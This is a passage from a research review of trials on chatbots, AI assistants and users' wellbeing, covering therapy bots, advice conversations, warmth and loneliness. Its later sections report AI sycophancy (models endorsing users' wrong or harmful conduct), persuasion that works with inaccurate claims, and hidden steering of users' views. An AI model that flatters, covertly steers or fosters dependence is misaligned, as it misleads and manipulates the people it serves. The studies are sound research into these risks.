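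HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* reports that, among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of those using Kai no longer had them after treatment, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. Because the group therapy had barely worked for anxiety, this is weak evidence that Kai would beat effective therapy. On depression, Kai did about 2 points better than the waitlist but no better than group therapy. It had no effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

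The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) concludes that such chatbots could be a scalable resource within mental health services. But according to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai also has a human support team available at all hours, which the system alerts when someone seems to be in danger.

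Students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, the opposite of what happened with Mindsurf, though Kai's researchers asked about intentions and Mindsurf's asked about actual visits. Losing interest in therapy is harmless for a student whose anxiety has gone, but more worrying for someone with trauma, whom Kai did not help.

### People who were mostly well

The app Flourish is for people who, like most users of a general-purpose assistant, are less distressed than the participants in those three trials. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, talks it over and then suggests something to do, such as taking a walk outdoors or paying someone a compliment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish with 486 undergraduates at three American colleges. Students in the app group had to use it at least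 twice a week for six weeks, and the others were on a waitlist.

By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 SD. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience and mindfulness. Some of these differences arose because the control group got worse during the term. The groups did not differ detectably in depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general.

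The evidence for these small gains is weak. Cachia and colleagues measured about a dozen outcomes and tested whether the groups diverged over time on each. Six of the main tests were statistically significant, but for each of them, chance alone would produce a result that strong 2% to 5% of the time. A strict correction for a dozen tests lowers the threshold to about 0.4%, and none of the six would pass. That correction is harsh for outcomes this closely related, and the results mostly point the same way. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it, but those who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties. An independent trial with an active control group would be more informative than another trial like this one.

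The longest of these trials found no benefit. It tested Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in late 2026, enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, and the other half got a children's book each month. Gallagher reports that after 12 months the groups did not differ detectably in depression, anxiety, sleep, emergency visits or postnatal check-ups.

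The researchers paid participants 50 cents a question, up to $45, and 98% asked at least one, so lack of use does not explain the result. But most participants had little room to improve. The median depression score at the start was 3 out of 27, so a typical participant could not have improved by the 3.5 points seen with Therabot even if every symptom had vanished. The estimate is also imprecise. Rosie's estimated effect on depression was a quarter of a point, with a plausible range from about one point better to half a point worse. One point is roughly 0.2 SD on the usual spread of scores, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

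A chatbot's usage data can be misleading. Participants who used Rosie most had higher anxiety at the end than those who used it less. The likeliest explanation is that worried parents ask more questions, although this comparison can't rule out harm. In a separate finding, participants who were pregnant when they joined reported 40% more complications if they had Rosie. The researchers suggest that Rosie may have made people more aware of symptoms, or that the difference is due to chance.

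Chatbots can help some new mothers. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes a trial of 184 women who had given birth within six months and had screened positive for symptoms. Compared with a waitlist, Woebot produced large improvements within six weeks. Unlike in Rosie's trial, the participants were distressed, the control group got nothing and the chatbot taught therapy techniques.

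### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

To estimate the forgone benefit, the most important comparison is between a chatbot designed to help and an ordinary assistant. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in a small trial of 147 adults from English-speaking countries who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, in which the client works out a small next step toward what they want. Another used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. The third group only filled in questionnaires, and the researchers asked them not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

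After three weeks, depression scores had improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind (0.47 SD) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (0.44 SD) than with questionnaires alone. Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change that matters to patients, a threshold that Therabot narrowly passed. Neither ChatMind nor ChatGPT had a clear effect on anxiety, wellbeing, or scores on a second depression questionnaire that also covers daily life.

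ChatMind's advantage over ChatGPT was therefore 0.2 points, or 0.03 SD. With only 44 and 60 people in the groups, the study was too small to establish that the two are equally good. The plausible range runs from an advantage of 0.46 SD for ChatMind to one of 0.39 SD for ChatGPT. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. Kuta and colleagues planned the study as a pilot and did not specify in advance that they would compare ChatGPT with questionnaires. They also recruited some participants through an app with the same owner as ChatMind, though that is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT did so well.

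The ChatGPT users in the trial also used it differently from ordinary users. The researchers told them to talk to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them, and emailed every participant twice a week to remind them about the study. A floor-only assistant would have given the same replies but would never have suggested the conversations. If regular conversations about one's troubles help, suggesting them may provide a large part of the forgone benefit, and a developer could do that without building a therapy product.

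People in the ChatGPT group were also more likely to complete all nine conversations (62%, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group). Signing up for ChatMind took an extra step, and some people may have found its fixed session format tedious.

Pooled results from the trials are inconclusive. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the newest meta-analysis of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The meta-analysis covers 20 randomised trials and found that the chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.21 SD, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.41, but had no statistically significant effect on anxiety. When the researchers used a more cautious method, which allows for the small number of trials and the differences among them, the range for depression included zero. They judged 14 of the trials to be at high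 risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months.

An average of 0.21 SD is smaller than the effect of Mindsurf and slightly below the 0.27 SD that Du and colleagues estimated for scripted chatbots. There is little sign so far that better conversation makes a chatbot more effective, though it would be surprising if it made one less effective, and the two averages come from different sets of trials. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in young people, found reliable effects on depression for scripted chatbots and for those that select from prepared replies. Its estimate for generative chatbots was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

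Very few trials compare a chatbot with another conversation. The meta-analysis that Yesil describes found that users felt no closer bond with generative chatbots than with other conversational programs. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, chatbots reduced students' anxiety by 0.44 SD against passive or minimal controls. Its two comparisons with a conversational control both tested the same chatbot, MYLO, and the range for depression ran from more than 0.5 SD in one direction to nearly 1 SD in the other. There is therefore very little evidence on whether a purpose-built chatbot works better than an ordinary one.

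### Exercise and diet

In coaching trials, researchers can measure what people do as well as how they say they feel, so these trials can avoid one weakness of the mental health trials. They can also give both groups the same app but remove the language model from one group's version.

Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bloom*, tested an exercise app they had built at Stanford University. Its coach, Beebo, asks people about their goals, motives and daily circumstances, and draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that elicits people's own reasons to change instead of telling them what to do. The app uses those conversations to write weekly plans and notifications. It also shows a lock-screen garden that grows as the user makes progress. The comparison version kept the plans, tracking, notifications and garden but had no coach and no text from a language model. The trial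 randomly assigned 54 people to one version or the other for four weeks and collected activity data from their wearables.

People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app as the other group. They came to believe more strongly that their activity was doing them good, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Their plans were more varied, and they completed slightly more of what they planned. But they were no more active overall, and the number of people getting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled in both groups.

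Jörke and colleagues suggest that a change in attitude may come first and help people keep exercising later. That is plausible, but four weeks is too short to tell. The trial was also too small to detect a modest difference in activity, and the researchers designed it mainly to learn how people use such a coach. It can't show that either version worked, because everyone in it had an app and people who join an exercise study are probably about to exercise more anyway. The result is best read as a warning about time spent in an app, which rose fivefold with no visible difference in physical activity.

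A seven-week trial of diet coaching was just as discouraging. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) started with a scripted chatbot that reads a person's food diary and reports how well they are meeting their goals. They gave this version to 26 people. Another 27 got a version in which a language model reworded the messages for variety. The other 28 got the reworded messages plus counselling from a language model trained on examples of dietary struggles and supportive replies. The counselling was available at any time, and the chatbot also offered it unprompted every Friday, which few other trials have done.

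People with counselling moved 3.3 percentage points closer to their calorie goals, compared with 0.6 points for those with the basic chatbot, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Of 18 comparisons between the groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. The groups did not differ reliably in mood. Those with counselling used the chatbot on more days, perhaps because of the Friday offers.

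In a separate test, Li and colleagues had shown outside judges the original and reworded messages side by side. The judges preferred the reworded ones about 65% of the time, yet the rewording had no detectable effect on how people ate or felt. Song and colleagues found a similar result with tailored messages about exercise, so the message people prefer seems to be a poor guide to which one will help.

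Public funders paid for the diet trial, and nobody involved appears to have been selling the chatbot. The trial's main weakness is that its technology was poor, even for its time. The language model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading models, and it did not use the food diary when giving advice. Some participants found the counselling generic. One complained about a reply describing snacking as a way to fuel the body, which could encourage the habit they were trying to break. Many also struggled to make the chatbot understand them. Current assistants would do much better on all of these points, so the trial is weak evidence about what they could achieve.

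### Why the results differ

Six of these comparisons measured depression on nearly the same scale. Five used the PHQ-9, and the sixth, by Mindsurf's researchers, used a version with one fewer question.

| Chatbot | Participants at the start | Comparison | Advantage in points | Measured at | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Clinical symptoms | Waitlist | 3.5 | 4 weeks | Gallagher |
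| ChatMind | Not in treatment | Questionnaires only | 2.7 | 3 weeks | Kuta and colleagues |
| Kai | Mild to moderate distress | Waitlist | 2.0 | 12 weeks | HCPLive |
| Mindsurf | At least mild distress | No app | 1.5 to 1.6 | 1 to 6 months | Angelucci and colleagues |
| Rosie | Few symptoms | Book club | 0.2 (may be chance) | 12 months | Gallagher |
| ChatMind | Not in treatment | ChatGPT | 0.2 (may be chance) | 3 weeks | Kuta and colleagues |

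Distress at the start probably explains much of the pattern. People with more symptoms have more room to improve and may also have more reason to do the exercises. The table can't prove this because the trials differ in many other ways, but the Mindsurf trial is a cleaner test because everyone in it had the same app. Women who began with the worst mental health gained the most, even though they did not use the app the most. Estimates of the forgone benefit should therefore count only people who are struggling in the share of users with an occasion. Applying Mindsurf's 0.29 SD to everyone who uses an AI assistant would greatly overstate the loss.

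The comparison group matters at least as much. In the table, every clear benefit for depression comes from a comparison with no treatment, and both trivial ones come from a comparison with something else. Kai's advantage over group therapy for anxiety, which is not in the table, is an exception, but that therapy was hardly better than nothing. The results against waitlists can't establish that a purpose-built chatbot has a large advantage over ChatGPT. One small trial can't establish that the advantage is about zero either, and the comparison of Rosie with a book club is little evidence about ChatGPT. The Mindsurf trial is a partial exception, because women in its control group were free to use whatever assistants they already had. The researchers do not report how many did, but if many did, some of the 0.29 SD is a benefit beyond that of an ordinary assistant.

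The effect of a programme's structure is harder to judge. Mindsurf and Kai guide people through exercises, whereas Rosie mostly answers questions, which may be partly why Rosie did not help. But unstructured conversations with ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind's structured sessions. The two findings are compatible if people benefit from having a reason to come back and talk about the problem, rather than from a script for each session. Rosie's users had a reason to return because they were paid 50 cents a question, but they were paid whatever they asked about.

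Conversations with a chatbot also have to lead to action. In the Mindsurf trial, improvements in sleep and in habits such as exercise and going out accounted for between a third and a half of the gain in mental health. That estimate comes from a mediation analysis, which looks at how far one change accounts for another but can't rule out that feeling better led women to sleep better. The estimate does fit the finding that the gains outlasted the conversations. In Bloom, both groups already had plans, tracking and reminders to turn intentions into exercise, so a coach had less to add. The coach might have looked much more effective compared with a control group without those tools.

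This suggests that an assistant could help the woman with the resignation letter more by suggesting one thing to try that night, such as a fixed bedtime, and offering a short plan for the following weeks than by inviting her to talk about her sleep. Mindsurf's results give some reason to expect that a habit she adopts in the first month will last after she stops discussing it. They are much weaker evidence that she will accept the offer, because every woman in that trial had answered an advertisement about her emotional wellbeing.

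## Trials of general-purpose assistants

People with a problem at work or in a relationship may well take it to the AI assistant they already have open instead of looking for a coaching app. Several large trials of this found almost no effect on wellbeing, but in most of them the comparison group also talked to an AI, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### One conversation about a personal problem

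The largest trial of personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it and filled in wellbeing questionnaires. They then talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They repeated the questionnaires straight afterwards, and about 95% returned to repeat them two to three weeks later.

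The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. People in eight of the groups talked to GPT-4o about the problem they had chosen. For each of these groups, the model received a different combination of three instructions, from none to all three. One instruction stressed safety and drew on methods from psychological therapy. Another asked for specific, concrete advice. The third gave the model the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers to personalise its responses. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o for the same 20 minutes about a hobby or interest.

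At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o makes suggestions whatever the subject, in about four of every ten exchanges. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the model suggested.

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on topics including mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, into a single score on which one unit is roughly one standard deviation. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, partly because talking about a hobby had cheered people up. Two to three weeks later the gap had effectively disappeared, at 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better.

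People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at the follow-up. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the same gap in the hobby group was 0.17, and advice about a hobby is unlikely to be better for people than advice about their health or marriage. The gaps probably arise because people who are ready to make a change, or whose lives are going fairly well, are more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later.

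Averages can also hide harm to a few people. By the follow-up, roughly 6% to 8% of people in each group had moved above the usual clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or had clearly worsened on one of those scales. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, who had only talked about hobbies. But the trial had an unusual safeguard, a second model that checked every reply and blocked any that seemed harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful message, so an assistant without such a filter might do slightly worse.

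Personalisation was the only one of the three instructions that made a measurable difference. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than with unpersonalised advice. But people who got personalised advice were no better off than people who had discussed a hobby (a difference of 0 ± 0.06). The researchers suggest that personal details offset some of the harm of dwelling on a problem, though the 0.05 gain is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

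All the figures on following advice rely on self-reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead used real money. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average was £26 among people who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, £28 among those who talked to another participant, and £30 among those who got no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Yet people rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 SD.

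One reason may be that the AI went along with what the person already had in mind in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Some of the 75.6% in the British trial may likewise have followed advice to do what they already planned to do. Decisions about charity are very different from decisions about sleep or drinking, so this is only a reason for caution about self-reports.

### The instruction drawn from therapy

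The easiest way for a developer to make an assistant try to benefit its users, rather than only avoid harming them, is to add a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues tested fairly directly whether that is enough. Half of the people in the advice groups talked to a model with a safety instruction that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy and research on goal-setting.

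Instructing GPT-4o to use therapy methods made no measurable difference to wellbeing, or to whether people followed the advice or thought it had helped. It also did not change how often the model produced something harmful. The instruction did affect GPT-4o's replies, which contained slightly fewer suggestions. The same analysis detected a gain of 0.05 from personalisation, so it would probably have detected a similar gain from the therapy methods. Asking the model for concrete, actionable advice did not improve wellbeing either.

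Two things limit what this result shows. The instruction was mainly about safety, and GPT-4o already gave very little harmful advice without it, so there was little to improve. Also, therapists who set goals with a client return to those goals the following week, which no prompt can make a model do in a single conversation. The result is good evidence that a better prompt will not make one chat more beneficial, but much weaker evidence about an assistant that could check in later.

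### When the control group talks to an AI too

A trial that compares two kinds of AI conversation measures only the difference between their effects. If one group discusses a personal problem and the other discusses a hobby, the trial measures the effect of discussing the problem instead of the hobby. It doesn't measure the effect of anything the conversations share, such as 20 minutes of friendly attention, a chance to put thoughts into words and a few suggestions to try. Finding no difference could mean that both conversations help or that neither does, just as a trial that finds no difference between aspirin and ibuprofen for headaches can't show whether either drug works.

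In the British trial, wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up. This suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect, but the trial can't establish that because it had no comparison group that went without a conversation.

This matters a great deal for whether AI is good for people, but less for the forgone benefit, because the user of a floor-only assistant is also talking to an AI. The woman who wants help with her resignation letter has a conversation either way, so the forgone benefit is whatever a few minutes on her sleep and drinking would add. The trial is quite close to that comparison, since the researchers had people spend 20 minutes on a personal problem when they might have talked about something else. If anything, the control was too strong at first, because drafting a resignation letter is unlikely to cheer people up as much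 as a chat about gardening does.

The trial also differs from an unrequested offer because people in the advice groups knew they were there to discuss a problem. So we can use it to judge the value of the conversation after someone accepts an offer, but not the value of raising the subject with someone who would never have raised it themselves.

It also tested a small dose on people who mostly had little wrong with them. Participants were not selected for distress, and they talked for only 20 minutes, whereas users of Therabot and Mindsurf spent several hours with those chatbots.

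### A month of conversations

The best evidence on repeated use comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To create the versions, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the person's life. They then made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of that direction.

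They also decided at random whether each person would discuss emotional and personal matters or British political issues, and whether the model would remember earlier conversations.

The warmer versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this effect shrank over the month. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After four weeks, warmth had made no difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (the estimate was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 SD either way). Warmth also made no clear difference to social health, and memory had no effect on either outcome.

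People who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. To see whether this was harm or a missed benefit, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had only one conversation and returned a month later. Those who had talked about their feelings every weekday were no better or worse off than this group, while those who had talked about politics were doing a little better. The researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the 20 emotional conversations gave no benefit rather than causing harm.

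Warmth had drawbacks that the wellbeing scores did not show. People who had used the warmer versions were sadder when the conversations ended and more eager to seek AI company in future. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. There was roughly one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. Any plan to make an assistant more caring should count this as added harm, particularly since the warmth brought no lasting gain.

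In an earlier trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, by text or by voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that loneliness fell slightly during the month, but so did the time people spent socialising. Because everyone in the trial used the chatbot, it could not show whether the chatbot caused either change, and the researchers pointed out that holidays or the season could explain both.

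People assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT ended up very slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but also less emotionally dependent on it. Heavy users were lonelier and socialised less, which is the result that attracts most attention. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk for longer.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which American adults had 12 conversations with GPT-4o about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. GPT-4o agreed with some people, stayed neutral with others and challenged the rest. The three groups did not differ in how good or bad they felt over the three weeks. Researchers have now varied an assistant's warmth, its use of therapy methods and its willingness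 to disagree, and each time found little effect on wellbeing.

### Advice and company from other people

An assistant could help someone directly and still leave them worse off if they stopped turning to friends. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of 992 people that tested part of this. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing relationships with an AI, on subjects such as setting boundaries and showing affection. For one group, the model had no information about the person. For another, it had access to the previous days' conversations, and for a third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

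After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice than at the start, but people in the questionnaire group were not. The questionnaire group ended up 0.29 SD more comfortable consulting an expert than the group without personalisation, and 0.25 SD more comfortable asking a friend, though the second difference could be chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model drawing on a questionnaire seems more obviously like a machine, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend and can more easily replace one.

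That explanation is a guess. Every group used an AI, so the trial can't show that AI caused the fall. Thinking about difficult relationships for five days might make anyone warier of asking people for help. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. Two ways of personalising advice that a developer might treat as interchangeable could therefore have different effects on a user's other relationships.

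In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 28-day ChatGPT trial and found that daily conversations had shifted people's preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. They also ran experiments in which people spent five minutes talking to another person, GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6 (a 2026 model) about an emotional experience. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human.

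A change in preference is harmful only if people lose something by it, and there is some evidence that they do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Some texted another student chosen at random, some chatted with an AI built to be a supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which served as a minimal control activity.

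The most informative comparison with no AI at all comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Between May and July 2026, the researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. More than four in five participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial tested everyday use rather than AI companionship.

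Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among those who had given up AI for the full period. They saw more people in person and spent no less time working. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change detectably. Some described asking family for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks could earn $80 for doing so, compared with less than $6 for the others. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts. The effect on loneliness is also small enough that a modest bias could produce it.

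Even so, this trial gives a rough estimate of the effect under the floor, which the other trials leave unknown. Having an ordinary assistant for two weeks seems to add nothing measurable to an average user's wellbeing and may make them a little lonelier. The trial also suggests a benefit that a floor-only assistant would never offer. An assistant drafting the resignation letter, for example, could ask whether the user has talked to anyone who knows her workplace. Zhao and colleagues recommend that developers build assistants that encourage contact with other people, but they did not test one.

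### Little to gain, or the wrong kind of help?

If an assistant's advice does little for anyone, users lose little when an assistant that only avoids harm doesn't volunteer it. But advice might help a good deal when it comes with exercises and follow-up, even if it fails in loose conversation. In that case the forgone benefit could be large, and these trials would have tested the wrong way of delivering advice.

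The case that the benefit is small rests on precise results from the two British trials, which had more than 4,000 participants in total. The researchers tried concrete advice, personal details, therapy methods, memory and warmth, but none of these produced a lasting gain over the comparison conversation. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the top of the plausible range for the effect of advice was 0.04 SD. If that effect lasted half a year, the benefit would be 0.02 SD-years per person, about a seventh of the benefit of Mindsurf.

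Mindsurf, which combined conversation with exercises, is also the best reason to think the format was at fault. No participant in the trials of general-purpose assistants got a plan for the coming weeks with check-ins from a person or program. The instruction to give concrete advice came closest, but specific advice given once is very different from continued help in following it.

But two findings count against the simplest versions of this argument. A 20-minute chat may be too short to help, but people in the month-long trial gained nothing from discussing their feelings over 20 conversations. Structure also does not seem essential, since ChatGPT did about as well as a structured chatbot in the small trial by Kuta and colleagues.

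The results may instead differ because of who took part. Mindsurf's users all began with some distress, whereas the two British trials recruited a cross-section of the public, many of whom probably had no problem that a few weeks of advice could improve. Mindsurf was also compared with no app, which is an easier comparison.

A large benefit for a few people could disappear in the average. Suppose one in ten participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues was struggling, and the advice helped each of them by 0.3 SD, about as much as Mindsurf did, while the rest gained nothing. The average gain would be 0.03 SD, which is within the range the trial left open. The month-long trial is harder to reconcile with this, because emotional conversations had slightly worse results than political ones, and even a small average gain lies outside its range. But those participants discussed topics the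 researchers had set, which is not the same as getting help with a problem of their own.

The null results are good evidence that the forgone benefit is close to zero for most users, at least when the assistant would add only a conversation. They are much weaker evidence about people who have slept badly for two months and are drinking more each week. A trial of offering help would have to recruit such people and include a check-in a week later.

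Such a trial should also use a current model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, and the trials with 2026 models measured donations, preferences and loneliness, not whether the advice improved anyone's life. A current model's advice might help more, but three-quarters of people already said they had followed the older model's advice, so the improvement would have to come from recommending better actions, or from remembering the problem and asking about it again.

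## Experiments on persuading users and challenging their plans

When a user asks for help with a plan that looks like a mistake, an assistant can praise the plan, help without comment, or object, which the user may not welcome. A rule against harming users arguably forbids praising a plan that is likely to hurt them, but it allows helping without comment. The forgone benefit is therefore the difference in users' wellbeing between an assistant that objects and one that helps without comment. The best-known experiments instead compare an assistant that objects with one that approves, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it is.

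### How often models approve of bad conduct

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Developers can accidentally cause it by training models on users' ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it by giving 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or was considering 48% more often than people did.

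The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

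For a third test, Cheng and colleagues collected 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. A typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the statements, so it clearly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. Newer models may do better, since several of the 11 tested are now old.

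### What one agreeable reply did

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out whether this affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up either to take their side or to disapprove.

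People who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable model came away more certain that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In the imagined disputes, this willingness fell by 21% and 28%. The 10% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because people know far more about their own quarrels than they can learn from one reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

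People preferred the agreeable replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A warm or mechanical tone made no difference to how the replies affected people's judgement, and neither did telling people that a human had written them.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of this effect an assistant that only avoids harm would forgo. An assistant that helped without comment would presumably leave people somewhere between the two groups. Cheng and colleagues noticed that people often read neutral replies as approval, which suggests that helping without comment has some of the same effect as praise and can still influence a user's decision.

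Willingness to apologise is also an odd measure of the user's own wellbeing, because much of the benefit of an apology goes to the other person, and the forgone benefit covers only the user. The researchers did not check whether anyone apologised in real life, or whether apologising helped.

### How well AI can argue

An objection is useful only if it can change someone's mind, and AI is now very good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

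The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points. AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

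AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

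A persuasive assistant can talk people out of good plans as well as bad ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants assistants to challenge users' plans. Suppose an assistant objects to 100 plans and one user in ten backs down, whatever the merits of the plan. If 70 of the plans were bad, the assistant has prevented seven mistakes and caused three. If only 40 were bad, it has prevented four and caused six. An assistant that learns of a user's resignation from a single message has little idea which of these situations it is in.

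The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision about donating was undetectable after four and a half months. Fading matters a great deal for someone trying to drink less, who has to keep making the same decision, but it matters less for a decision made only once. If a challenge persuades the woman with the resignation letter to wait a week and she then finds a better way out, it doesn't matter whether she remembers the argument next spring.

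### Hidden steering and open argument

An assistant could also try to influence its users without telling them, for example by slipping a remark about alcohol into a recipe or mentioning the job market whenever work comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a political version of this on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

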